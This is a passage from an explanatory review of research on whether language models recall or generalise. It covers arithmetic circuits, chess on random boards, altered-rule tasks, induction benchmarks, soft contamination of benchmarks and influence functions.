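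The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows the dial with $T = 2$, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 provides a rough estimate of size. Many of the heuristics could therefore be readings from the helix. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to the Claude study, finds parts of both accounts in Claude's features. But some features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, don't fit a combination of waves.

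Researchers still disagree about whether the pieces form a single method. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they do, but couldn't isolate the step that combines the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a + b$. The helix also did worse than a purely statistical summary of the same size on three of six numerical tasks, including multiplying by 1.5. GPT-J got only 80.5% of the two-number sums right, whereas an exact dial method would make no mistakes. The errors could just mean that its dials are imprecise, but for now "a bag of heuristics" is the more modest claim and fits the evidence better.

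### A stored table that covers new sums

Whichever description is right, Claude's last-digit component is hard to classify as either recall or generalisation. Claude has stored "6 plus 9 ends in 5", and its training text surely contained 6 + 9 = 15 many times. But this one entry applies to 200 of the 10,000 sums. If order doesn't matter, 55 such entries give the last digit of all of them, and of sums of longer numbers too. In the steering-vector account of the hidden city, training similarly stores one small item that the rest of the model can already use.

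By these definitions, applying the entry to 36 + 59 is generalisation by rule, because it doesn't depend on having stored that sum or a similar one. The heuristics are also rules, though each is narrow and gives only part of an answer. The model can recall a small fact and use it to work out a larger one, so there may be no single answer to whether it recalled the result or worked it out.

Lindsey and colleagues didn't withhold any sums from Claude's training, so the claim that its table covers unseen sums rests on how the component behaves rather than on a direct test. Training doesn't guarantee such coverage. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), models scored about 98% on additions and subtractions like those in training but 0% on a held-out case, even after prolonged training. Tests that change the network but not its training text also can't show which documents taught a model its table.

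### Do large models grok during pretraining?

If large models learned arithmetic as the small networks did, they should first memorise sums and later switch to a general method. Nikankin and colleagues looked for this switch in published copies of Pythia-6.9B saved throughout its training, and did not find it. The heuristics built up gradually, and those present at the end of training already accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution in earlier copies. In every copy they examined, switching off 25 of the relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

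However, the earliest copy they examined came after 23,000 of 143,000 training steps, because earlier ones were bad at arithmetic. A memorising stage could have begun and ended before then.

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) examines whether grokking occurs in pretraining generally. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) looks for it in grammar by testing saved copies of models on pairs of sentences, only one of which is grammatical. It also cites an argument that models learn to copy text in a grokking-like way. Pretraining is hard to compare with the training of small networks, which saw the same few thousand sums thousands of times. It involves far fewer passes over the data, so there may be no period when a model gets all its training examples right but fails on new ones.

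### How complete are these explanations?

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in the successful cases it captured only a small fraction of what happens in the model. The substitute also reconstructs the original computation imperfectly, with a normalised error of 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A similar substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, though Ameisen and colleagues had left out the prompts on which the model was most confident.

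When the researchers study a single prompt, they add a correction that makes the substitute's output match Claude's exactly. This restores the missing computation but doesn't explain it. Their experiments changing features in Claude itself are therefore stronger evidence than the traced paths alone.

The method also shows what information moves from one word to another, but not why the model moves it. This is a large gap in the *Polymer* example. Before Claude can add 36 to 1959, it has to recognise a journal citation, retrieve something about when the journal began, and select addition as the right operation. Lindsey and colleagues explain convincingly how Claude gets the last digit, but that is the easier part of the problem, and they leave open how it does these earlier steps in such varied texts.

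These studies are also limited by their use of small numbers. The open models treat each small number as a single token, so they can produce the whole answer in one step. With longer numbers, a model usually has to write the sum in pieces from left to right, and the first digit can depend on a carry from the last. For example, 4,445 + 5,554 is 9,999, but 4,445 + 5,555 is 10,000. A rough estimate and a last digit aren't enough here, because the model has to work out the carries before it starts writing.

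*The Shape of Addition* (2026) studies this problem for sums of several numbers. At each position, the correct digit is

$$s = (r + c) \bmod 10$$

where $r$ is the total of the digits in that column and $c$ is the carry from the column to its right. With five numbers, a column of nines adds up to 45, so the carry can be as large as 4. The study found internal states organised around the ten digits. This fits the idea that models compute digits as separate quantities, but doesn't by itself show that they handle carries reliably.

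*AI-rithmetic* (2026) finds that modern language models often use error-prone strategies for addition, although transformers can in principle add exactly. A simple calculator beats even the larger models, especially beyond 50 digits. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says that researchers still have no unified account of how language models do arithmetic. So far, the best evidence for an exact general method comes from tiny networks trained only on addition.

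## Chess positions and random rules with few precedents

Researchers can vary how closely a task resembles anything likely to be in a model's training texts and see how quickly the answers get worse as the resemblance decreases. This is useful for commercial models, because researchers can rarely look inside them and don't know exactly which texts the developers used. If a strange case is no harder than a familiar one, a model that applies a rule should do about as well on both, while a model that relies on recall or on similar cases should do worse on the strange one.

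Chess suits this approach because its rules stay the same, while its positions range from ones that thousands of players have faced to ones that no game has ever reached. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested models on 500 positions of each of three kinds:

- **Known openings** occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
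- **Random-move positions** arise when each side makes ten random legal moves from the start. The researchers discarded any that were in the database.
- **Random boards** have the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on randomly chosen squares.

Each model received the position as a line of text listing the pieces row by row, and had to give the best move. Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human, then scored the move by how much it worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn (centipawns):

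$$\text{loss} = \min\big(\max(0,\; E_{\text{before}} - E_{\text{after}}),\; 1000\big)$$

Here $E$ is Stockfish's evaluation from that player's point of view. A move that reduces an advantage of 1.5 pawns to 0.3 has a loss of 120. Losses under 50 are minor inaccuracies, and those far above 100 are blunders. An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000.

The table gives the average loss, with the share of illegal moves in brackets.

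| Model | Known openings | Random-move positions | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 648 (63%) | 893 (82%) | 989 (96%) |
| GPT-4o | 175 (14%) | 514 (28%) | 849 (68%) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 (3%) | 441 (21%) | 838 (65%) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 (0%) | 70 (0%) | 287 (12%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 14 (0.2%) | 207 (8%) | 729 (52%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 35 (2%) | 434 (17%) | 830 (72%) |

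(Each model gave its move in two notations. The GPT rows use one and the other rows use the other, but the choice made little difference to the overall pattern.)

Every model's moves got worse at each step. On random boards, the GPT models without extended reasoning chose legal moves that were no better than legal moves picked at random. Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their strongest evidence, because the rules for legal moves are the same in every position.

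On one random board, White was in check and had a pawn one step from becoming a queen. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning captured a piece with a knight, but both moves left the king in check. These moves would be natural in many ordinary positions, so the mistakes look like analogies to those positions. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 dealt with the check but gave up a winning position, playing the same move as a program that picked legal moves at random.

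### Did newer models and longer reasoning close the gap?

Without extended reasoning, newer models improved much more on familiar positions than on unfamiliar ones. The average loss in known openings fell by about 70% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and by another 70% from GPT-4o to GPT-5. On random boards it fell by only 9% and then 6%.

Extended reasoning made a much larger difference, reducing GPT-5's average loss on random boards from 838 to 287 and its illegal moves from 65% to 12%. The difference between its losses on random boards and in known openings also fell, from about 780 to 280. Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless argue that reasoning widened the gap, because the loss on random boards went from about 16 times the loss in known openings to about 25 times. That ratio grew only because the loss in known openings fell by an even larger proportion.

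They also point out that GPT-5 wrote about 17,000 tokens per random board and 3,400 per known opening, so each thousand tokens reduced its loss by 3.8% on random boards, compared with 22.5% on known openings. They conclude from this that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. That conclusion goes too far, because any position that takes longer to work out will show a smaller gain per token. And if reasoning mostly helped GPT-5 retrieve stored positions, it's hard to see why it prevented so many illegal moves on boards that nobody had ever played.

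### Are random boards simply harder?

The player to move was in check on 54% of random boards, compared with 0.4% of known openings. This makes random boards harder, because a player in check may only make moves that end the check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves on 22% of the random boards where it was in check, but on only 0.9% of the others, even though those were also unlike any board in a real game.

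Check doesn't explain all of the models' errors, though. When GPT-4o was not in check, its rate of illegal moves still rose from 33% in random-move positions to 52% on random boards. The 72% for Claude Opus 4.6 is partly due to answers in the wrong format. The model was told to give only a short structured answer, but on 200 of the 500 random boards it reasoned in plain text until it reached the length limit. Without those answers, the figure is 54%.

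Pleiss and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that learned chess by playing against itself. With two seconds per position, it never made an illegal move, but its average loss ranged from 4 to 54 across the three kinds of position. If the lowest loss was on known openings and the highest on random boards, its loss grew about 14-fold, nearly as much as GPT-5's did with minimal reasoning. This result doesn't show whether random boards are harder or just less familiar, because they are also unlike the games Leela learned from.

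No humans took the test. People also rely on familiar arrangements of pieces, so they would probably choose worse moves on random boards, at least under time pressure. Pleiss and colleagues expect that people would still play legally. They cite an experiment in which players looking for a double check made errors less than 1% of the time, even when unfamiliar letters replaced the usual piece symbols. But those players could see a board, so a fairer comparison would give people only the line of text that the models received.

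### Changing one rule of a familiar task

Researchers can also change the rules of a common task instead of choosing unusual cases. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models of the time on 11 tasks altered in this way. In chess, they swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops and asked whether a short sequence of opening moves was legal. Normally, a knight can go from g1 to f3 on the first move. After the swap, it starts on f1, so it can reach g3 but not f3. A model that has only learned which openings are common will misjudge which of these moves are legal.

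For programming, they described a language called ThonPy, which is identical to Python except that it numbers positions in a list or string from one instead of zero. The expression `"abcd"[1]` gives "b" in Python and "a" in ThonPy. For addition, they changed the number base. The sum 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9, where 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over.

A model might fail such a test because it misunderstood the instructions, so Wu and colleagues also asked an easier question about each changed rule, such as where the knights and bishops start. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly but still did much worse on the altered tasks than on the originals. For arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

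If a model used one general method for both versions, and they were equally difficult, it should score the same on each. If it had only memorised the usual version, it should do no better than chance on the altered one. Most scores on the altered versions fell between these two levels, so the models relied partly on the familiar version but had also learned something that applied to the altered one.

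Other results support this reading. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but much rarer. At the same time, models that did better on the ordinary version of a task usually did better on the altered version too, as one would expect if both drew on a shared ability. Giving the models up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap on addition problems but didn't close it.

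A model that had the general method could still do worse on the altered tasks, because strong habits can interfere with a rule without replacing it. Someone who has played chess for twenty years may still reach for the usual opening despite understanding that the knights and bishops have swapped places. Some altered tasks may also be harder in themselves; for example, base 11 needs an extra digit. Wu and colleagues suspect that humans could adapt if they had enough time, but they did not test any people.

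These prompts state the altered rule, so the model only has to apply it. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which models have to discover the rules. Researchers added hidden rules to the normal rules of games, showed eight models a few legal plays, and asked them to work out the rules. The models included OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, and GPT-4o, which doesn't. As the title suggests, extended reasoning can make models worse at this task, whereas in chess GPT-5 could use its reasoning to apply rules it already knew.

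### Rewriting strings by random rules

Researchers can also make precedents unlikely by drawing the rules at random. The model can't predict which rules will be drawn, so the prompt has to supply examples. These tests therefore measure in-context induction. They provide little evidence about how a model generalises from its training text, although it must have learned in training how to look for patterns in a prompt.

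Hua, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *InductionBench*, used random rules for rewriting strings of letters. Each rule changes or deletes a letter when certain other letters stand next to it. The rules belong to three classes, which differ in where the rule looks. Take a rule that changes "a" to "b" when the neighbouring letter is "b":

| Class | Where the rule looks | "baa" becomes | "aab" becomes |
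|---|---|---|---|
| Input strictly local | Original letters to the left | "bba" | "aab" |
| Left output strictly local | Rewritten letters to the left | "bbb" | "aab" |
| Right output strictly local | Rewritten letters to the right | "baa" | "bbb" |

In the first class, the last "a" of "baa" stays the same because the original letter before it is an "a". In the second class, that letter has already become a "b", so the last "a" changes too. The third class works through the string from right to left.

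The prompt names the class, the alphabet and the size of the window, which is the number of letters that matter, including the one that changes. With this information, a small set of examples is enough to identify the rules. For an alphabet of two letters, a window of two and the first class, six pairs will do:

```
a  -> a       aa -> aa      ba -> bb
b  -> b       ab -> ab      bb -> bb
```

Only "ba" changes, and it becomes "bb". So "a" becomes "b" after "b", and every other letter stays the same. The string "baa" isn't among the examples, but someone who has found the rule can work out that it becomes "bba".

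The problem grows quickly. With four letters and a window of four, the minimum set contains 340 non-empty strings. Hua and colleagues' formula gives four possibilities for a single rule with two letters and a window of two, but about 2.8 million for three rules with four letters and a window of four.

The next table shows how often a model's rules reproduced every example, for the first class and a four-letter alphabet. Each prompt contained twice the minimum number of examples, and each figure is based on ten random functions.

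| Model | 1 rule, window 2 | 3 rules, window 2 | 3 rules, window 3 | 3 rules, window 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 100% | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| o1-mini | 80% | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Scores in the other two classes fell similarly. The all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the collapse. In the hardest column, o3-mini still found 73% of the correct rules, but one missing or wrong rule usually causes an error on at least one example.

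Scores fell when Hua and colleagues added examples beyond the minimum needed to determine the answer, and came close to zero with four or five times that minimum. Repeating the same examples did much less harm, so the length of the prompt can't be the main reason. A systematic method would only need to check the extra examples against its rules, but the models seem to have treated them as more cases to account for. Some of their wrong rules covered single instances of a pattern without combining them.

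o3-mini came out in January 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to current models. Published algorithms also solve the problem efficiently. A current agent that can run code might simply program one, much as the coding agents got round Brainfuck by writing generators in Python.

### Knowing what kind of rule to look for

InductionBench prompts describe the kind of rule to expect. In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) tested models without such a description. Their rules were random machines with three internal states. Each letter, "a", "b" or "c", moves the machine from one state to another, and each state outputs 0 or 1. The model sees 30 letters and the output after each of the first 29, and has to predict the output after the 30th.

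A shorter example uses a machine that outputs 1 whenever the number of "a"s so far is even:

```
a0b0c0a1b1c1a0a1b1b1c1c1a0a?
```

There are six "a"s, so the answer is 1. A program could also get this right without counting, because the last four characters, "1a0a", appear earlier in the string, followed by a 1. Gupta and colleagues used this kind of lookup as a baseline. Their best version used the longest match it could find, up to five preceding characters.

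| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always giving the more common output | 68.9% |
| Lookup with up to five preceding characters | 93.5% |
| Trying every possible three-state machine | 96.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, the best language model without hints | 88.7% |
| GPT-5 without hints | 83.6% |
| GPT-5, told that a three-state machine produced the string | 96.7% |

Without hints, every language model, including GPT-5, did worse than the lookup program. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models can't generalise to entirely new language problems of this kind. But given a hint about what kind of rule to look for, GPT-5 did as well as an exhaustive search and better than lookup, which weakens that conclusion considerably. It also scored 96.6% when the prompt described the machine without technical terms, as a house with red and green rooms joined by portals.

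So GPT-5 could find the particular rule once it was told what kind of rule to look for, but it was much worse at working out the kind by itself. That is still a failure of induction, since scientists aren't told in advance what form a law will take. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with the hint, while o3-mini gained up to 18 points from the description of the house. In a second task, where models had to complete strings that a machine would accept, the description raised GPT-5's score from 77.9% to 87.5%, still below the 91.7% for lookup. GPT-5's results come from only 30 machines, but the differences in the first task are too large to be chance.

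Random rules may not be new either. There are only 78,786 three-state machines of this type, and some, such as those that track a remainder after division by three, are textbook exercises. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out precedents in the training text, but random sampling ensures that the test doesn't favour well-known machines.

*CellARC* (2025) uses a different family of rules, called cellular automata, in which each cell in a row takes a new value that depends on its neighbours. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 62.3% on one set of 100 puzzles and 48.1% on another designed to test extrapolation. The paper compared it with a small network trained on such puzzles and a non-neural baseline, taking the better of the two results for each puzzle. Even with this unfair advantage, the pair only slightly beat GPT-5 on the first set (65.4%) and reached just 35.5% on the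 extrapolation set. GPT-5 therefore led only on the set where patterns learned from similar puzzles should have helped least.

### Using a pattern without stating it

A model can apply a pattern correctly without being able to state it. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports that some models learned to sort objects by a hidden logical rule about as well as people did. The researchers caution that the models may have computed a complicated function that labelled these objects correctly without using anything like "and" or "or".

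A more recent result suggests that stating the rule can even lower performance. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on puzzles that give a few pairs of expressions and ask the solver to continue the pattern. When the model answered directly from the examples, it scored 67.4% with five attempts. When it had to write down a rule, check it against the examples and revise it, its score fell to 27.8%. The researchers suggest that putting a pattern into words loses details, and that each revision loses more. A more elaborate method of stating and refining rules raised the score to 63.1%.

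This fits either a model that draws analogies with the examples and then describes them badly, or one that has a rule too intricate to describe briefly. The GPT-3.5 models that learned functions from scattered examples could also predict outputs for functions they couldn't define.

### Can training improve induction?

Everyday induction is less certain than the string and machine tests, where enough examples leave little doubt about the answer. Someone who has seen a tennis player win two matches can conclude that she is probably good, but can't be sure how good. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to teach models to draw this kind of conclusion.

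They had a language model invent over 10,000 short scenarios, such as a sports contest with a handful of results, and questions about each one. A language model then turned every scenario into a probabilistic program, which sets out how hidden facts (a player's strength) lead to visible ones (wins and losses). Running the program backwards from the results gives a probability for each possible strength. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100 into steps and fine-tuned two small open models to reproduce the whole distribution, using the penalty

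$$-\sum_k p_k \log \hat{p}_k$$

where $p_k$ is the program's probability for step $k$ and $\hat{p}_k$ is the model's. Ordinary training puts all the weight on the one token that came next. Here a model that is certain of a single answer pays a high price if the evidence leaves several open.

The researchers held back entire patterns of evidence from training, such as a player who wins consistently but loses once, to check that the models weren't just learning templates. The fine-tuned models came much closer to the programs' answers on these patterns than the original models did. Training only on sports also helped with healthcare scenarios, and training on more varied subjects helped further. The models' estimates also moved closer to human judgements.

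In one check, the researchers edited a scenario step by step so that the results increasingly favoured a player called Jamal. The original model's estimate of his strength levelled off towards the end, while the fine-tuned model's estimate kept rising, as the program's did. This suggests that fine-tuning taught the model to take more account of the evidence, not just to give more cautious answers.

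The comparison with stronger models is less convincing. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers differed more from the programs' answers than those of the original 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 did. But each program contains assumptions about how much strength varies and how much luck matters. Other assumptions could be just as reasonable, and Gemini may have reasoned well from those. The agreement with human judgements is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the programs being correct.

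### Games without instructions

In all of these tests, someone else chooses the evidence, but in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games, players gather it themselves. The games come without instructions, so players have to try things to find out what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of the games, but the leading models scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. Pleiss and colleagues cite these low scores as evidence that models lack flexible reasoning.

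That figure describes only the models of the time and doesn't show why they failed. They may have been unable to work out the rules, or may have lost track of what they had already tried.

How well a model keeps track depends partly on the harness, the software that connects it to the games. The harness sends the model the result of each move, carries out the model's next action, and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still use.

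A player who forgets what a button did ten moves ago can't work out the rule behind it. Whether managing memory well should count as part of induction depends on what one wants to measure, but a player who uses notes to infer a rule is still doing induction.

High scores on such a test are also hard to interpret. A model may do well because it is good at discovering rules, or because its developers trained it on similar games after the test became public, which made the hidden games more familiar.

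## Tracing answers back to the training text

When the training text is available, researchers can search it for a test item or similar cases instead of inferring their presence from a model's answers. They can also estimate how much each document contributed to an answer.

Developers routinely do a simple version of this search to keep test items out of the training data. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for runs of 13 words shared by a test item and a training document, and for GPT-4 it looked for shared runs of 50 characters. Exact matching catches copies but misses most paraphrases. For example, one problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, so that `[1, [2, 3]]` becomes `[1, 2, 3]`. The training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish its training text, contains a function that does the same job (Spiesberger, Vazquez and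 colleagues, 2026, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*). The wording, the variable names and even the method are different, so exact matching wouldn't connect the two, but a model that had learned the training example could solve the exercise.

Spiesberger and colleagues call the presence of such semantic duplicates "soft contamination". When they ran published filters on the duplicates they had found, the best single filter removed 6.5% of the duplicates for CodeForces, a set of contest programming problems, and 0.27% of those for MBPP. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively.

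### Searching by meaning

To find duplicates that share no wording, Spiesberger and colleagues used an embedding model, a network that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

Researchers compared four benchmarks with all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of its pretraining text. For each test item in MBPP and CodeForces, they took 100 of the closest matches from each of five datasets, and a language model judged whether each match was a duplicate. A training item counted as a duplicate if it posed the same task or a more general one, or if it supplied the key idea.

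| Benchmark | Content | Found in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Short Python exercises | Semantic duplicates of every problem |
| CodeForces | Contest programming problems | Semantic duplicates of 75.9% of problems |
| ZebraLogic | Logic grid puzzles | Exact copies of at least 49.5% of puzzles |
| MuSR | Murder mysteries | Nothing |

Spiesberger and colleagues describe the first two figures as lower bounds, because they searched only part of the pretraining text and the judge missed some duplicates. However, false matches inflate the figures. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of pairs, a problem with no duplicates would have a 63% chance ($1 - 0.99^{100}$) of at least one false match among 100 candidates. In a hand-checked sample, the judge accepted up to 5.5% of pairs that weren't duplicates. A stronger model then rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of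 these errors, but it's hard to say how many remained.

The share of problems whose single closest match was a duplicate is a safer figure, because the judge has far fewer chances to make a mistake. It was about 90% for MBPP but 28.4% for CodeForces. So most of the easy exercises have a close precedent in the training data, while the evidence for contest problems is weaker.

### What training on duplicates does

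A duplicate in the training data may not affect a model's score. To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark. They tested it on the original versions of those items, on the other half, and on a related benchmark. The semantic duplicates were new, and language models wrote most of them. For MuSR, for example, the researchers kept the logic of each mystery and generated a new story around it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

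| Benchmark and type of duplicate | Before | Duplicated items | Other items | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3 → 29.3 |
| MBPP, exact | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |
| ZebraLogic, exact | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrased | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |

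Exact copies of MBPP exercises helped mainly with those same exercises, as expected from recall. Semantic duplicates helped almost as much with exercises that had no duplicate in the fine-tuning data as with those that did. On MuSR, both types of duplicate raised scores equally on the half of the test items with duplicates and the half without. Training on items merely similar to the test items made little difference on MuSR and MBPP, and lowered the ZebraLogic score to 22.9%.

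Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow generalization" if it extends to other items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The term describes how widely the gain extends, not how the model produces its answers. Every mystery in this part of MuSR has two suspects, and the evidence concerns means, motive and opportunity. A model that learned to check these for each suspect would improve on all of the mysteries and perhaps on nothing else. By the definitions used here, that would be generalisation by a narrow rule. A model that compared each mystery with stored ones might improve in the same way.

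The evidence that the gains don't spread further is also thin. The benchmark related to MuSR is so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28% on it before fine-tuning, when guessing gives about 24%. The one for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic grids. HumanEval, the comparison for MBPP, is the best matched, and scores on it rose by nearly 12 points after training on semantic duplicates. Those duplicates included varied solutions with a comment above each line, so they may simply have taught the model to write better Python.

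Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how common duplicates are, to test whether a realistic number would affect test scores. About 40% of the matches they sampled from the 0.1% of the data closest to each MBPP exercise were duplicates of that exercise, or roughly 4 duplicates per exercise in every 10,000 training examples. They mixed duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries into ordinary fine-tuning data at this rate. After ten passes over the data, three open models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the *other* 125 mysteries than models trained without duplicates.

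That rate is generous, though, because it comes from the benchmark with the most duplicates and they applied it to one with none. Because they duplicated 125 mysteries at once, one training example in 20 was a murder mystery. For Olmo 3, part of the gap also arose because the comparison model got worse in the later passes.

Exact copies of ZebraLogic questions were unintentionally included in the data for the last stage of Olmo 3's training, in which the model practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers. Its ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. It had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage, where the search found no duplicates. Even if the copies caused all of the later increase, most of the improvement came from something else.

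### How much did one document matter?

Finding a duplicate in the training text doesn't show that the model used it. Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, how its answers would change if a document were removed from that text.

Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the average penalty over $N$ documents as small as possible. Now suppose that one document $x$ gets a little extra weight $\varepsilon$:

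$$\theta^*(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[ \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i, \theta) + \varepsilon L(x, \theta) \right]$$

Here $L$ is the penalty on a document. The influence of $x$ is the rate at which the best weights, and therefore the model's answers, change as $\varepsilon$ rises from zero.

A toy example shows how this works. Let the model have a single weight $\theta$, let the "documents" be the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and let the penalty be half the squared distance between $\theta$ and each number. The best $\theta$ is then the average, 5. Extra weight on the 9 moves it to

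$$\theta^*(\varepsilon) = \frac{5 + 9\varepsilon}{1 + \varepsilon}$$

which at first rises by 4 for each unit of $\varepsilon$. Deleting the 9 means setting $\varepsilon$ to $-1/3$, so the estimate is $5 - 4/3$, or about 3.7. The true average of 2 and 4 is 3. The estimate is poor because the 9 makes up a third of the data. A single document among millions has far less weight, so a straight-line estimate should be much closer.

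For a model with many weights, the influence of $x$ on an answer is

$$I(x) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^{T} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(x, \theta^*)$$

where $f$ is the log probability of the answer. The vector $-\nabla L(x, \theta^*)$ is the direction in which the document pushes the weights, and $\nabla f$ is the direction that would make the answer more likely. The score is high when the two line up. The matrix $H$ measures how sharply the penalty on the whole training text curves as the weights move, so $H^{-1}$ discounts changes that the rest of the text resists.

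With 7 billion weights, $H$ would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to compute. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used an approximation that Grosse and colleagues had scaled up to large models in 2023. It treats the network's layers as independent and ignores the attention layers, which move information between words. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues also estimated $H$ from a sample of 100,000 documents, stored the answers' gradients in compressed form, and ignored the effects of fine-tuning.

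Despite these shortcuts, the scores pick out documents that matter. To check this, Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then removed 2,000 of them and trained again. Accuracy was 57% when they removed examples at random and 38% when they removed the most influential ones. This supports the method for fine-tuning, but the same check would be too expensive for pretraining.

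### Answers for facts, procedures for arithmetic

Ruis and colleagues applied the method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model they used 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 simple mathematical ones. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations. Both also calculated the slope of a line through two points. For every question, the researchers ranked the same 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the model's written answer.

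They then looked for the answer itself among the 500 most influential documents. For factual questions, they found it 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For mathematical questions, they found it only twice for the smaller model (reported as 7.4%) and never for the larger.

The influential documents for mathematical questions often explained how to do the calculation. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 included documents that gave the method in code or as a formula. One influential document was a JavaScript function that finds the equation of a line from two points, and contains the step

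```
const m = (y2 - y1) / (x2 - x1);
```

A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others, even though the numbers differed. Most factual questions showed no such overlap. To check that similar wording wasn't the cause, the researchers used control questions that stated the slope and asked the model to repeat it. These mostly showed no overlap either.

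Code played a large part in the models' arithmetic, but adding more of it wouldn't necessarily help. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, appeared near the top of the rankings about ten times as often as chance would predict, and other code about twice as often. But code was also overrepresented at the bottom, among the documents that made the answers less likely.

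Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models answer mathematical questions by applying procedures learned from many documents, rather than by retrieving the answers. The overlap between questions is good evidence for this. The absence of the answers from the highly ranked documents is weaker evidence, because influence scores, like counterfactual memorisation, can miss what a model has memorised from many documents. The model may well have stored "7 − 4 = 3" from so many documents that none of them ranks highly.

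The comparison is also uneven, because the documents contained few complete answers to the mathematical questions. In a further search, Ruis and colleagues found documents that answered single steps and checked how many of them ranked in the top 0.02%:

| Model | Documents answering a mathematical step | Of these, in the top 0.02% | Documents answering a factual question | Of these, in the top 0.02% |
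|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 43 | 9 | 73 | 35 |
| 35 billion parameters | 7 | 4 | 17 | 15 |

For the smaller model, documents with factual answers ranked highly more than twice as often as those with mathematical steps. For the larger model, the difference is smaller and is based on only seven documents with mathematical steps. A random document would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of ranking this highly, so individual steps seem to matter somewhat.

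Another possibility is that the models rely on rare documents that the sample missed, since 5 million documents are only part of the pretraining text. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the documents they found were so relevant and their influence was so consistent across questions.

The study doesn't distinguish between a model applying a general rule and one drawing an analogy to similar cases. Many influential documents were worked examples with different numbers, which a model could use as analogies. Others stated the method outright, so the model only had to apply it to new numbers rather than infer it from examples.

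### Do a model's probabilities follow the counts?

A cheaper approach is to count. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, paired phrases from test questions with related phrases from the answers, and counted how often each pair appeared together in the training documents. If $C$ stands for these counts, the estimate for an answer phrase $s^y$ given a question phrase $s^x$ is

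$$P(s^y \mid s^x) = \frac{C(s^x, s^y)}{C(s^x)}$$

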